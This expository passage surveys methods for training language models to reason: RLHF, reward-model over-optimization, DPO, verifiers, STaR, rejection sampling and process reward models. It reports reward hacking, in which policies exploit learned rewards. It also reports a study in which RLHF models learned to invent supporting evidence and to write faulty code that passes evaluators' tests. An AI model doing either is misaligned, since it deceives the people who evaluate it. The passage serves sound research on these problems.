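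Labelers preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, but mixing ordinary pretraining text into the PPO updates reversed most of the decline.

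The labelers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose data they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 70%. Ouyang and colleagues say their training aligned the language model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with human values in general.

### When the learned reward stops being a guide

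A policy trained hard enough against a reward model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they trained a series of policies that moved increasingly far from the reference policy. Labelers liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model's scores rose as human preference fell. This is called over-optimization, a form of reward hacking.

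Human judgments are too expensive to track how response quality changes throughout optimization, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. On these labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

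They optimized in two ways, by PPO and by best-of-N, which samples $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient). In the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with $N$ up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000.

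Independent random noise in the proxy score can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent random error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy are then, on average, 1 point above average in true quality. Selecting by this proxy raises true quality less than it raises the proxy score, but it doesn't lower it on average. If the gold score falls, the errors must therefore be of another kind. For example, they may be largest on the unusual responses that optimization finds.

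Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. At a given distance from the initial policy, runs with the KL penalty had no better gold scores than runs without it, so the penalty helped no more than stopping training early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. Their gold model also shares the proxies' architecture, so the experiment may understate how much a reward model differs from people.

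Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%, because $\log M$ doubles and the limit grows with its square root. The formula also implies that the permitted divergence should grow with $\log M$. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted the peak gold scores well, but for the smallest proxy, $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost equally well.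 Aouad and colleagues simulated the effect of reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled responses, and have not yet tested the formula on a policy trained with PPO.

The errors are often mundane. In one case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. Policies also learn to repeat themselves or write too much, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review. The review describes averaging the scores of several reward models so that a mistake in one counts for less. Averaging does little to correct a bias that all the models learned from the same labels, such as favoring long answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends both limiting the policy's drift and changing the reward, for example by capping it. Limiting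 drift doesn't fix an unreliable reward, and very strong optimization can still exploit a reward that has been changed.

### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

RLHF with PPO keeps four networks in play: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the first two are enough. Their method, DPO, rests on a known solution to the KL-penalized objective. For any reward $r$, the best possible policy is

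$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Nobody can use this formula directly, because computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible response. But it can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

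The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy. If $q_w$ is the preferred response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and $q_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected response, the loss is

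$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q_w - \beta \log q_l\big)$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and the predicted preference is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the predicted preference rises to $\sigma(0.5 \log 4)$, or about 0.67. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is stronger when the policy's implied rewards rank the rejected response higher.

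In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did, and it matched or beat existing methods on summaries and short dialogues. It also needs no sampling during training. But the pairs it trains on usually come from the model before training, so nobody judges the new kinds of response that the policy moves toward. The Pong agent went wrong under similar conditions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found, with GPT-4 as the judge, that DPO over-optimizes. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described how DPO's win rates changed with distance from the reference model, and correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimization.

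### What reasoning research took over

Methods for training reasoning took three parts from RLHF: the learned reward, the KL penalty and PPO's clipped update. GRPO, for example, keeps the clipping but replaces the value model with the average reward of several responses. Preference training is still used alongside the newer methods, and DeepSeek-R1's training included a stage of it. According to Lambert, it now mainly adjusts style and other qualities that are hard to measure, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance on tasks with checkable results.

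A preference is a poor signal for reasoning because it covers the whole response. If a labeler prefers a flawless solution to the face-mask trace, the comparison does not record that the error was in the second step. The reward model would have to infer that from many other comparisons. The labeler may also miss the error, since both solutions end in 12.

People can also prefer a wrong answer because it is well argued, and RLHF then rewards the argument. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 7-billion-parameter models and questions about long passages. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and evaluators, some of them teachers and editors, had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In one set-up, the reward model was trained on a large public dataset of users' preferences between chatbots. RLHF with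 this reward model raised the evaluators' approval by 9.4 points but barely changed how often the model was correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. The trained models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. The evaluators might have done better with more time.

Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with almost no gain in correctness. The reward here came from running only the two simplest unit tests for each problem, to imitate the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write. After training, the model produced faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, and its code was harder to read.

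## Selecting good solutions and training on them

When a math problem has a known answer, a program can check whether a solution ends in the right number. The simplest way to use this check is to sample many solutions and keep the good ones. A developer can train a second model to pick the best solution for each new question, or fine-tune the original model on the solutions that passed. Neither method needs PPO or a value model.

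### Verifiers and best-of-N

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a dataset of about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. The problems take two to eight steps, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them. Hired writers wrote the problems and explained each solution in ordinary language. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or discarded those where the answers disagreed. In a further check on a small subset, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems.

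Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the written solutions. Extending the trend, they estimated that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the test problems this way, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. Their alternative was a verifier, which is an ORM, trained in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a generator on the training problems for two passes through the data.
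2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one by its final answer.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict that label after every token.

For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it scored highest. A generator and verifier with 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. The verifier did not help when the training set was small, probably because it memorized answers. The generator had to be trained only briefly, because further passes over the data kept raising its accuracy on a single try but lowered the chance that at least one of 100 samples was right, as the samples became too similar.

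Cobbe and colleagues were using best-of-N, with the verifier as the reward model. With a perfect selector, one correct sample would be enough, so accuracy would equal pass@N. For a problem that the model solves 30% of the time, five samples give

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 \approx 0.83$$

and ten give 97%. This holds for one problem at a time. If a model scores 30% on a test because it always solves three problems in ten and never solves the others, extra samples add nothing.

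A learned selector gains less because it sometimes ranks a wrong solution above a correct one, and a larger search is more likely to find such a solution. Cobbe and colleagues found that results from their 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier improved up to 400 samples per problem and then got worse, much as a policy does when it over-optimizes a reward model. Taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions worked better than choosing the single highest-ranked one. The vote worked best with the top three to five solutions out of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier beat a small generator with a large verifier, and suspected that the verifier often relied on rough cues.

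*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for the limit when a verifier simply accepts or rejects. If a share $p$ of the samples is correct, and the verifier accepts a share $T$ of the correct ones and $F$ of the wrong ones, the accuracy of the accepted solutions is

$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}$$

With $p = 0.3$, $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.2$, the limit is 66%. Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one, but it doesn't raise the limit. Running the verifier several times on each answer and taking the majority verdict can lower it. In one constructed example, 60% of the wrong answers each have a 75% chance of being accepted on a single run. Majority voting accepts nearly all of these, and the limit falls from 56% to 50%.

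### STaR: training on the solutions that worked

Best-of-N needs $N$ samples for every question a user asks. Training on selected solutions moves this sampling to the training stage. The idea comes from expert iteration, a 2017 method in which a slow "expert" uses search to improve on a fast network's choices, the network learns to imitate the expert, and the cycle repeats. Uesato and colleagues later ran expert iteration using ORMs and PRMs to select the samples.

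Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, replaced the expert's search with an answer key. Their algorithm, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a few worked examples and a large set of questions with answers:

1. Place the worked examples before each question, and let the current model write one solution by greedy decoding.
2. Keep the solutions that reach the right answer.
3. For every question the model got wrong, put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and let it try again. If the new solution ends in that answer, keep it and delete the hint.
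4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Repeat with the new model until accuracy stops rising.

Step 3 is called rationalization. Without it, the model learns nothing from the questions it fails and stops improving once it can't solve any new ones. Step 4 restarts training from the original model in each round to limit overfitting.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question:

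| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

A GPT-3 model thirty times as large, fine-tuned only on answers, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA. Rationalization made little difference on GSM8K, where it supplied solutions to only 0.5% of the training questions, but it sped up learning considerably on sums of up to five digits. One round raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model got 89.5% of all the sums right. The method needs a model that can already solve some problems, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on arithmetic.

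### Many samples per question

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps several solutions per question, whereas STaR keeps at most one. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on GSM8K and sampled 100 solutions per training question from each. They dropped solutions with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. Then they fine-tuned the base model on these solutions and the original data.

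This raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 35.9% to 41.7% on GSM8K and the 13-billion one from 43.0% to 49.1%, but barely changed the 33-billion one (54.6% before, 54.5% after). The largest model got 89 of its 100 solutions right, but they contained fewer than three distinct lists of equations per question, compared with about five for the smaller models. Variety seems to have mattered more than quantity, since keeping all the duplicates made little difference, while pooling solutions from several models raised the smallest model to 49.3%.

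Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, repeated the cycle on Google's PaLM 2 models and called the method ReST-EM. In each round the model generated 32 solutions to every MATH training problem, or 64 to every problem in APPS, a set of programming tasks with unit tests. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data, and fine-tuned the base model on them. Accuracy on MATH rose by 5.9 points for a smaller PaLM 2 and 6.3 points for the largest, so the gain did not shrink with size here. MATH is harder than GSM8K, which may have left the large model more room to improve.

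Repeating the cycle helped on MATH. The largest model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. On APPS, which has about a third as many training problems, the second round lowered the test score even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising.

On about 5,000 MATH questions with one solution each, Singh and colleagues also found that a model trained on its own solutions did better than one trained on solutions written by people. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, found the same when comparing a model's own solutions with those from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their explanation is that a model already assigns fairly high probability to solutions like its own, so it has less to memorize.

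Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning. Developers still use it to train models to reason. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for physical-world tasks that was trained with a round of rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning.

### Filtering as reinforcement learning

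Fine-tuning on one's own correct samples looks like imitation, but it is also a basic form of reinforcement learning. The expected reward on a question $x$ is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$ over all possible responses $y$. Its gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to raise it fastest, follows from the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

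To estimate the policy gradient, we multiply the supervised fine-tuning gradient of each sampled solution $y$, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, by its reward and average over the samples. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong samples contribute nothing, and the update is supervised fine-tuning on the right ones. For a question with three correct samples out of eight, the estimated gradient is one-eighth of the sum of the three fine-tuning gradients. DeepSeekMath later extended this view to a common formula that also covers DPO, PPO and GRPO.

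The match is exact only for a single update on fresh samples. STaR and its successors make many updates on the same batch, and Zelikman and colleagues call their method an approximation to a policy gradient. Singh and colleagues explain that, over a whole round, the model learns to copy the correct solutions its earlier self produced. If it copied them perfectly, it would solve all of those training questions, so testing whether it has learned anything general requires new questions.

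### What the wrong samples are worth

Wrong samples have a reward of 0, so discarding them doesn't change the gradient in the formula. Subtracting a constant baseline $b$ from every reward gives wrong samples a nonzero weight. This doesn't change the average gradient over endless samples, because the probabilities of all responses must still add up to 1, but it does change the update from a small batch. If three of eight samples are correct and $b = 3/8$, the correct ones get a weight of $+5/8$ and the wrong ones $-3/8$, so the update also directly pushes down the probability of the wrong responses.

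The difference is clearest on a question the model always solves. The true gradient and the update with a baseline of 1 are both zero, but filtered fine-tuning still makes whichever solutions the model happened to sample more likely. Over many rounds, this can concentrate the policy on a few ways of solving each problem.

Experiments show such a narrowing. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO, which also uses wrong samples, with a method that trains only on correct ones and draws new samples in every iteration. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three math tests from 23.6% to 56.3%. Training only on correct samples raised it to 52.3%, or to 56.1% with PPO's clipping added. The clipped version learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed as the variety of its responses collapsed, and GRPO overtook it. *Rethinking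 Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise found that training only on correct samples quickly reduced variety, while training only on wrong ones preserved it, and that using either kind alone harmed reasoning.

The gap was much wider when the correct samples were drawn only once, from the model before training. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a synthetic counting task, using 73 questions that it sometimes solved. Accuracy on test problems was 67.3% before training, 66.9% after rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 77.8% after GRPO. Fine-tuning reached 70.1% with three rounds of fresh samples. GRPO drew fresh samples 300 times, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage came from using wrong samples and how much from using new ones. In another run, with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard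 questions, only 595 of the 7,961 solutions that passed the filter were for hard questions.

Keeping wrong samples is also risky, because training can lower their log-probability without limit, whereas the log-probability of a correct solution can't rise above 0. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives this as the reason why filtered fine-tuning is stable, while lowering the probability of old wrong samples can ruin a model.

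A wrong solution may also contain many good steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a base model on 19,000 wrong solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model did far better on AIME 2024 than the standard instruction-tuned version, though worse than one trained on correct solutions. In experiments by Setlur and colleagues, the gain from wrong solutions depended on finding the bad step. They sampled continuations from each step of a wrong solution to find the one from which the model was least likely to recover, then used DPO to make the model prefer a correct solution to the wrong one cut off at that step. This helped as much as having eight times as many training problems, while training on the model's own correct solutions helped as much as having twice as many. Ordinary DPO, which compared whole correct and wrong solutions, brought no improvement.

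### Right answers from wrong steps

All these methods keep a faulty trace if its answer is right. The face-mask solution would pass every filter, including Yuan and colleagues' calculation check, since 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12 are both correct. A verifier would learn to score it as a success, and fine-tuning would teach the model to write "2 days in a day".

The filter favors better reasoning on average. When Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank explanations of correct CommonsenseQA answers, they were 30% more likely to rank STaR's above those the model wrote before STaR training. But bad steps that get through harm the model. Setlur and colleagues took correct solutions and inserted steps that usually led the model to a wrong answer, but kept the final answers correct. Training on these solutions made the model worse than before, and it often wrote more such steps.

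The problem grows with difficulty. Suppose that a sample is sound with probability $\alpha$, and that an unsound one still passes the check with probability $\epsilon$. The share of unsound solutions among those that pass is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, this is about 5% for a problem the model solves soundly half the time, and 49% for one it solves soundly one time in twenty. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They also had human experts check solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of solutions when the model had needed two attempts to get one accepted, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Training data is therefore least reliable for hard problems, which are the ones a model has most to learn from.

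Trying to get more solutions to hard problems can make this worse. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly instead of giving hints, the model's written arithmetic became nonsense. Hints have a similar weakness, since a model given the answer can write steps that only appear to lead to it. Singh and colleagues found that giving such hints, known as rationalization, produced many more faulty solutions with correct answers, and left it out of ReST-EM.

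A second language model could read the steps and remove the bad traces, but the two judges that Rao and colleagues tested missed many of them. Experts rejected 49% of the solutions that had taken five to eight attempts, while one judge rejected 24% and the other 13%.

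## Human labels for each step

Rao and colleagues needed human experts to find the bad traces that automatic judges had missed. A process reward model (PRM) trained on human labels learns to predict how human readers would mark each step. DeepMind and OpenAI established the method. DeepMind's 2022 study used grade-school problems and found that step labels hardly improved the final answers, while OpenAI's 2023 study used competition problems and found that they helped a great deal.

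### What the annotators mark

DeepMind's annotators looked for the first major mistake in a solution, whereas OpenAI's labeled each step positive, negative or neutral. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) defined a positive step as correct and reasonable and a negative step as incorrect or unreasonable. The neutral label was for ambiguous steps, such as a valid step that is a poor idea, and let the team decide later whether to count them as positive or negative.

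One solution in the PRM800K dataset tries to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The model first restates the goal and then proposes to factor both numbers. The labeler marked both steps neutral, the first because it is not wrong but makes no progress. The third step states that 200,000 equals $2^5 \cdot 10^4$, which is actually 320,000, and the labeler marked it negative. The model continues from this error and answers 320,000, which cannot be a factor of 200,000 because it is larger. The steps after the error have no labels.

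Labels usually stop at the first error because it is unclear what "correct" means after that, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes. A later step may, for example, follow validly from a wrong number. Stopping there also made OpenAI's comparison with outcome supervision fairer. Both kinds of label show that every step of a correct solution is right and that a wrong solution contains a mistake. The step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

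### From step scores to a solution score

Let $r_t$ be the PRM's estimate of the probability that step $t$ is correct, given the question and the steps before it. If the annotator found the first error at step $j$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{j-1} \log r_t \;-\; \log(1 - r_j)$$

For a solution with no errors, the loss is the sum of $-\log r_t$ over all steps. The PRM predicts the label as a single token after each step, so one pass over a solution produces all the scores.

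Suppose a solution has three steps, which the PRM scores at 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40. If the annotator marked the third step as the first error, the PRM assigned that location a probability of 0.98 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.40), or about 0.56, and the loss is 0.58.

Best-of-N needs one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct, here 0.37. Taking the minimum step score instead gives 0.40. The two results are close here because one doubtful step largely determines both, but they can differ much more for long solutions. Twenty steps at 0.98 each have a product of 0.67 and a minimum of 0.98. A three-step solution scored at 0.98, 0.98 and 0.75 has a product of 0.72 and a minimum of 0.75. Best-of-N would therefore select the short solution if it used the product, but the long one if it used the minimum.

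DeepMind's PRM needs neither rule, because its label for each step covers everything up to that point, and the last score therefore applies to the whole solution. An ideal PRM of this kind would score the three steps in the first example at 0.98, 0.93 and 0.37, and the solution as a whole would get 0.37. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that the product and the minimum work better than the last score for PRMs trained on OpenAI's kind of label, but that the last score works better when the labels estimate the chance of still reaching the right answer.

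### DeepMind's experiment on GSM8K

Uesato and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters. To find annotators, they tested 91 candidates on four solutions with known mistakes, and accepted the 21 who got at least three right. They wanted difficult cases, so they chose training problems on which the model's majority vote was wrong and had the annotators label three solutions to each. After dropping the work of four unreliable annotators, they had 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. Because they had so little data, they started the PRM from the parameters of the trained outcome reward model (ORM).

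They trained policies from two starting points. One was a model fine-tuned to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions, which they count as process supervision. The other was the base model with five worked examples in its prompt. They then ran up to five rounds of expert iteration, fine-tuning the policy on selected solutions, with three ways of selecting them:

- **By answer:** sample 96 solutions and keep those with the right final answer, as in STaR. For the imitation-trained model, they kept one of these per problem.
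- **By ORM:** sample 96 solutions and keep the one the ORM scores highest.
- **By PRM:** sample 96 candidates for the next step, keep the one the PRM scores highest, and continue from there until the solution is finished.

At test time, each policy wrote 96 solutions per problem. The final choice was by majority vote or by a weighted vote, in which each solution counts in proportion to its reward-model score. The table gives the results in percent, with trace error measured only on right-answer solutions:

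| Starting point | Expert iteration | Final choice | Final-answer error | Trace error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted | By answer | Majority | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation | None | Majority | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitation | By answer | Majority | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Prompted | By answer | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation | None | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation | None | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Prompted | By ORM | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |
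| Imitation | By ORM | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation | By PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The first two rows, neither of which involves a PRM, contain the best-known result. Training on answers alone gave nearly the same final-answer error as imitating human solutions, but a much higher trace error. The human step labels added little to what the ORM had achieved. Using the PRM instead of the ORM to choose among finished solutions lowered final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1%. The PRM was no better than the ORM for selecting training data. When the trained policies wrote only one solution by greedy decoding, final-answer error was 34.4% for the policy trained with the PRM and 31.2% for the one trained with the ORM.

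The trace error rates are uncertain because people often disagree about whether a step is wrong when the final answer is right. For each model, two annotators read each of 200 solutions with right answers. For the policy in the first row, which was trained on answers alone, both annotators found a mistake in 7.9% of solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. For the imitation-trained model, the figures were 4.8% and 18.0%. Training on answers alone did worse by either count, but the size of the gap is unclear, and differences as small as 4.4% versus 3.5% mean little.

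Uesato and colleagues print five randomly chosen solutions that annotators had marked as trace errors. In one, the model calculates that a leaking boat has taken in 1.6 liters but then gives 16, the correct answer. In another, which Uesato and colleagues would have accepted, the annotator objected only to a blank step before the answer.

The PRM's scores were also useful for deciding when not to answer. When the imitation-trained model skipped the 30% of questions on which its chosen solution scored lowest, final-answer error fell from 14.1% on all questions to 2.7% on the rest. Choosing the best next step at test time worked slightly worse than choosing among whole solutions. Often all 96 candidates for a step made the same mistake.

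### How an outcome model learned to check steps

The ORM did almost as well as the PRM, perhaps because its predictions matched the human step labels more often than the outcome labels, even though it was trained only on outcome labels. Averaged over all steps in 162 held-out solutions, its predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels 77% of the time.

If a solution goes wrong at the fifth step, the outcome label counts the first four as incorrect too, and a model given only those four has no access to the fifth. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) makes a related criticism, that outcome reward models (ORMs) are too pessimistic about intermediate steps because a later error can hide that earlier steps were right.

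But Uesato and colleagues found the same pattern at the last step alone, when the ORM has the whole solution as input. At that step, the two kinds of label differ only if a solution reaches the right answer through faulty steps. The ORM must therefore have scored most such solutions as incorrect, even though similar solutions were labeled correct in its training data.

Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the steps being easier to check than the answer. The ORM would have to solve the problem internally to judge the answer directly. A bad step is easier to recognize, and in mathematics it usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model trained to predict outcomes learns to detect bad steps. This would also explain why the prompted model's trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when training solutions were selected by ORM score instead of by answer. The face-mask trace always passes an answer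 check, but an ORM may give it a low score. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics.

### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues started with GPT-4 before any RLHF and trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, about 80 times as many labels as DeepMind had. To have enough training problems, they moved 4,500 test problems into the training set and tested on the remaining 500, which other researchers now use as MATH-500.

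To avoid paying people to read solutions with obvious mistakes, "Let's Verify Step by Step" selected solutions that its current process reward model (PRM) scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. The PRM was retrained several times as labels came in, and each new version was used to find the next batch. The outcome reward model (ORM) had a separate training set, because solutions chosen for their wrong answers would have suited it badly. That set contained 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem and was about ten times as large as PRM800K, the set of step-labeled solutions.

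For each test problem, the generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions. The PRM's top choice was correct for 78.2% of problems, the ORM's for 72.4%, and the majority vote for 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. Weighting votes by reward-model scores did not noticeably improve the results.

One fixed model wrote all these solutions. Lightman and colleagues chose not to improve it by reinforcement learning, so the 78.2% result shows how well the PRM selects solutions, but not whether its scores would make a good reward for training a policy. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes the work as "rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and credits process supervision with training a model to reason in ways people endorse. But the experiment used the labels to train only the reward model, so the announcement's safety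 argument applies to a future training method.

### The controlled comparison

The large PRM and ORM were trained on different solutions and different amounts of data, so the 5.8-point gap does not isolate the effect of step labels. The ORM's labels also count solutions as correct when they reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Repeating the experiment with human labelers would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label solutions for smaller models pretrained with about 200 times less compute.

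"Let's Verify Step by Step" sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and trained three kinds of reward model on the same solutions. The first was trained on a large process reward model's (PRM's) labels for each step, the second on the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution, and the third on whether the final answer was right. In best-of-500 tests, the models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size, and those trained on the PRM's overall verdicts clearly beat those trained on answer checks.

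The comparison separates two advantages of a PRM. The second kind of model beat the third because the large PRM's labels mark as wrong some solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The first beat the second because its labels also showed where the mistakes were. Lightman and colleagues consider the second kind the fairer baseline, since they think right answers reached by faulty reasoning may be unusually common in MATH. The result applies to human labels only to the extent that the large PRM's step labels match those people would give.

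They used the same set-up to measure the benefit of choosing which solutions to label, known as active learning. A small PRM, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen for labeling, 80% were the wrong-answer solutions it scored highest, and the rest were the highest-scoring of those that remained. Training on this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as training on randomly chosen solutions, judging by the slopes of two fitted lines. The largest selected set fell slightly below its line, perhaps because choosing 200 solutions out of 1,000 is not very selective. Retraining the small PRM during the selection process, as the team had done with PRM800K, made the process unstable and brought no further gain.

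### Newer exams

Lightman and colleagues also tested the large models on recent exams that were unlikely to be in the training data. These were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and the AMC 10 and 12, two mathematics contests. With 100 solutions per question, the percentages correct were:

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
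| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

The PRM came first on every exam, including two outside mathematics, although its labels covered only MATH problems. The samples are small, and in calculus the PRM beat the majority vote by three questions. The ORM did worse than the majority vote on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the AMC. So the step labels seem to have helped the reward model on unfamiliar material at least as much as on MATH. OpenAI cautioned that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

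### Why the two studies seem to disagree

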